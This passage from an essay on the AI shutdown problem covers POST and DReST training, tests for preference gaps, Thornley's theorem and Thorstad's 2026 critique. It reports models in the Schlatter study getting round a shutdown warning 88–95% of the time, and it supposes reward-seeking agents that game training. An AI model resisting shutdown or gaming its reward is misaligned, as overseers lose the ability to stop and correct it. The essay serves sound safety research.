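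The memo prompt could supply such a test. After training, the model should choose at random between the short run that scores 7 and the long run that scores 10, and it should prefer the 10 to the long run that scores 8. The test would then offer it only the 7 and the 8. If the model treats the 7 and the 10 as tied, it should always take the 7, because it prefers the 10 to the 8. If it instead has a preference gap between the two lengths, it should still choose at random. POST predicts this however far apart the scores are.

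The published prompts always include the best option of each length, so they do not test this comparison. The first version of the study offers indirect evidence. Its 1,000 test prompts used random coin values, and the longer run's coin was always worth more than the shorter run's. The DReST model still took the shorter run 564 times, but it never took a smaller coin when a larger one was available at the same length. A single ranking by coins, with occasional ties, would not produce this pattern.

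The model could also pass this test without a gap, by ranking each option by its share of the best result available at that length, which is what DReST rewards. The best short run and the best long run would then tie at 100%. If the 10 were removed, the 8 would become the best long run and tie with the 7. Such a model would have a complete ranking within each menu but no fixed ranking of results across menus.

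It also matters what the agent has learned to want. DReST gives every series of episodes a single number, so an agent that pursued the reward itself would have a complete ranking of series. If it could remember its earlier choices, it would alternate between lengths to get more reward. Researchers could check for this by showing a trained agent its earlier choices. An agent that had learned not to care about length would have no reason to use that information.

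### Is the protection worth its price?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether POST is needed and points to its drawbacks. He examines, among other arguments, Thornley's earlier theorem about an agent that can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on reliably prevents the press. One of these assumptions is that the agent is completely indifferent to tampering with the button for its own sake.

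Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and defying them. Concluding that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions threatened a catastrophe requires assuming that they are badly confused about what people want or care little about it.

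He also finds the experimental evidence limited. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly what to do. The task involved no serious harm, so Thorstad thinks the results are weak evidence about catastrophes.

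This objection does not count against POST as a fallback, because Thornley designed it for agents that turn out not to care about people's wishes. But the objection affects how much developers should be willing to give up for the protection.

Thorstad thinks neutrality has a serious drawback. He compares a neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they will be richer that way whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does as well as it can at each run length but ignores that it could make a longer run more likely.

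Thornley anticipates this comparison in his 2025 paper, using the example of a man who asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You would rather have the $10 whether or not someone smashes the windscreen, but you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely and you prefer an intact one. A POST-agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own ranking. But its user may well prefer the longer run. If the user in the first shutdown example wants paperclips, the agent's neutrality reduces expected output by a third, from 1.8 to 1.2.

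Thorstad notes that the loss in gridworlds has no upper limit. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 1,000, an agent that chooses at random collects 501 on average. With two lengths, the agent loses less than half of the best possible result, but with ten equally likely lengths it could lose almost 90%. Outside gridworlds, a neutral agent would not choose its own lifespan at random, and a user who wanted a longer run could often grant one. The loss is harder to avoid when nobody is there to do so. If losing power counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot would not use any resources just to keep its battery charged.

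The Usefulness score cannot detect this drawback, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and plan to train agents to satisfy Neutrality, then measure how much they achieve without adjusting for length.
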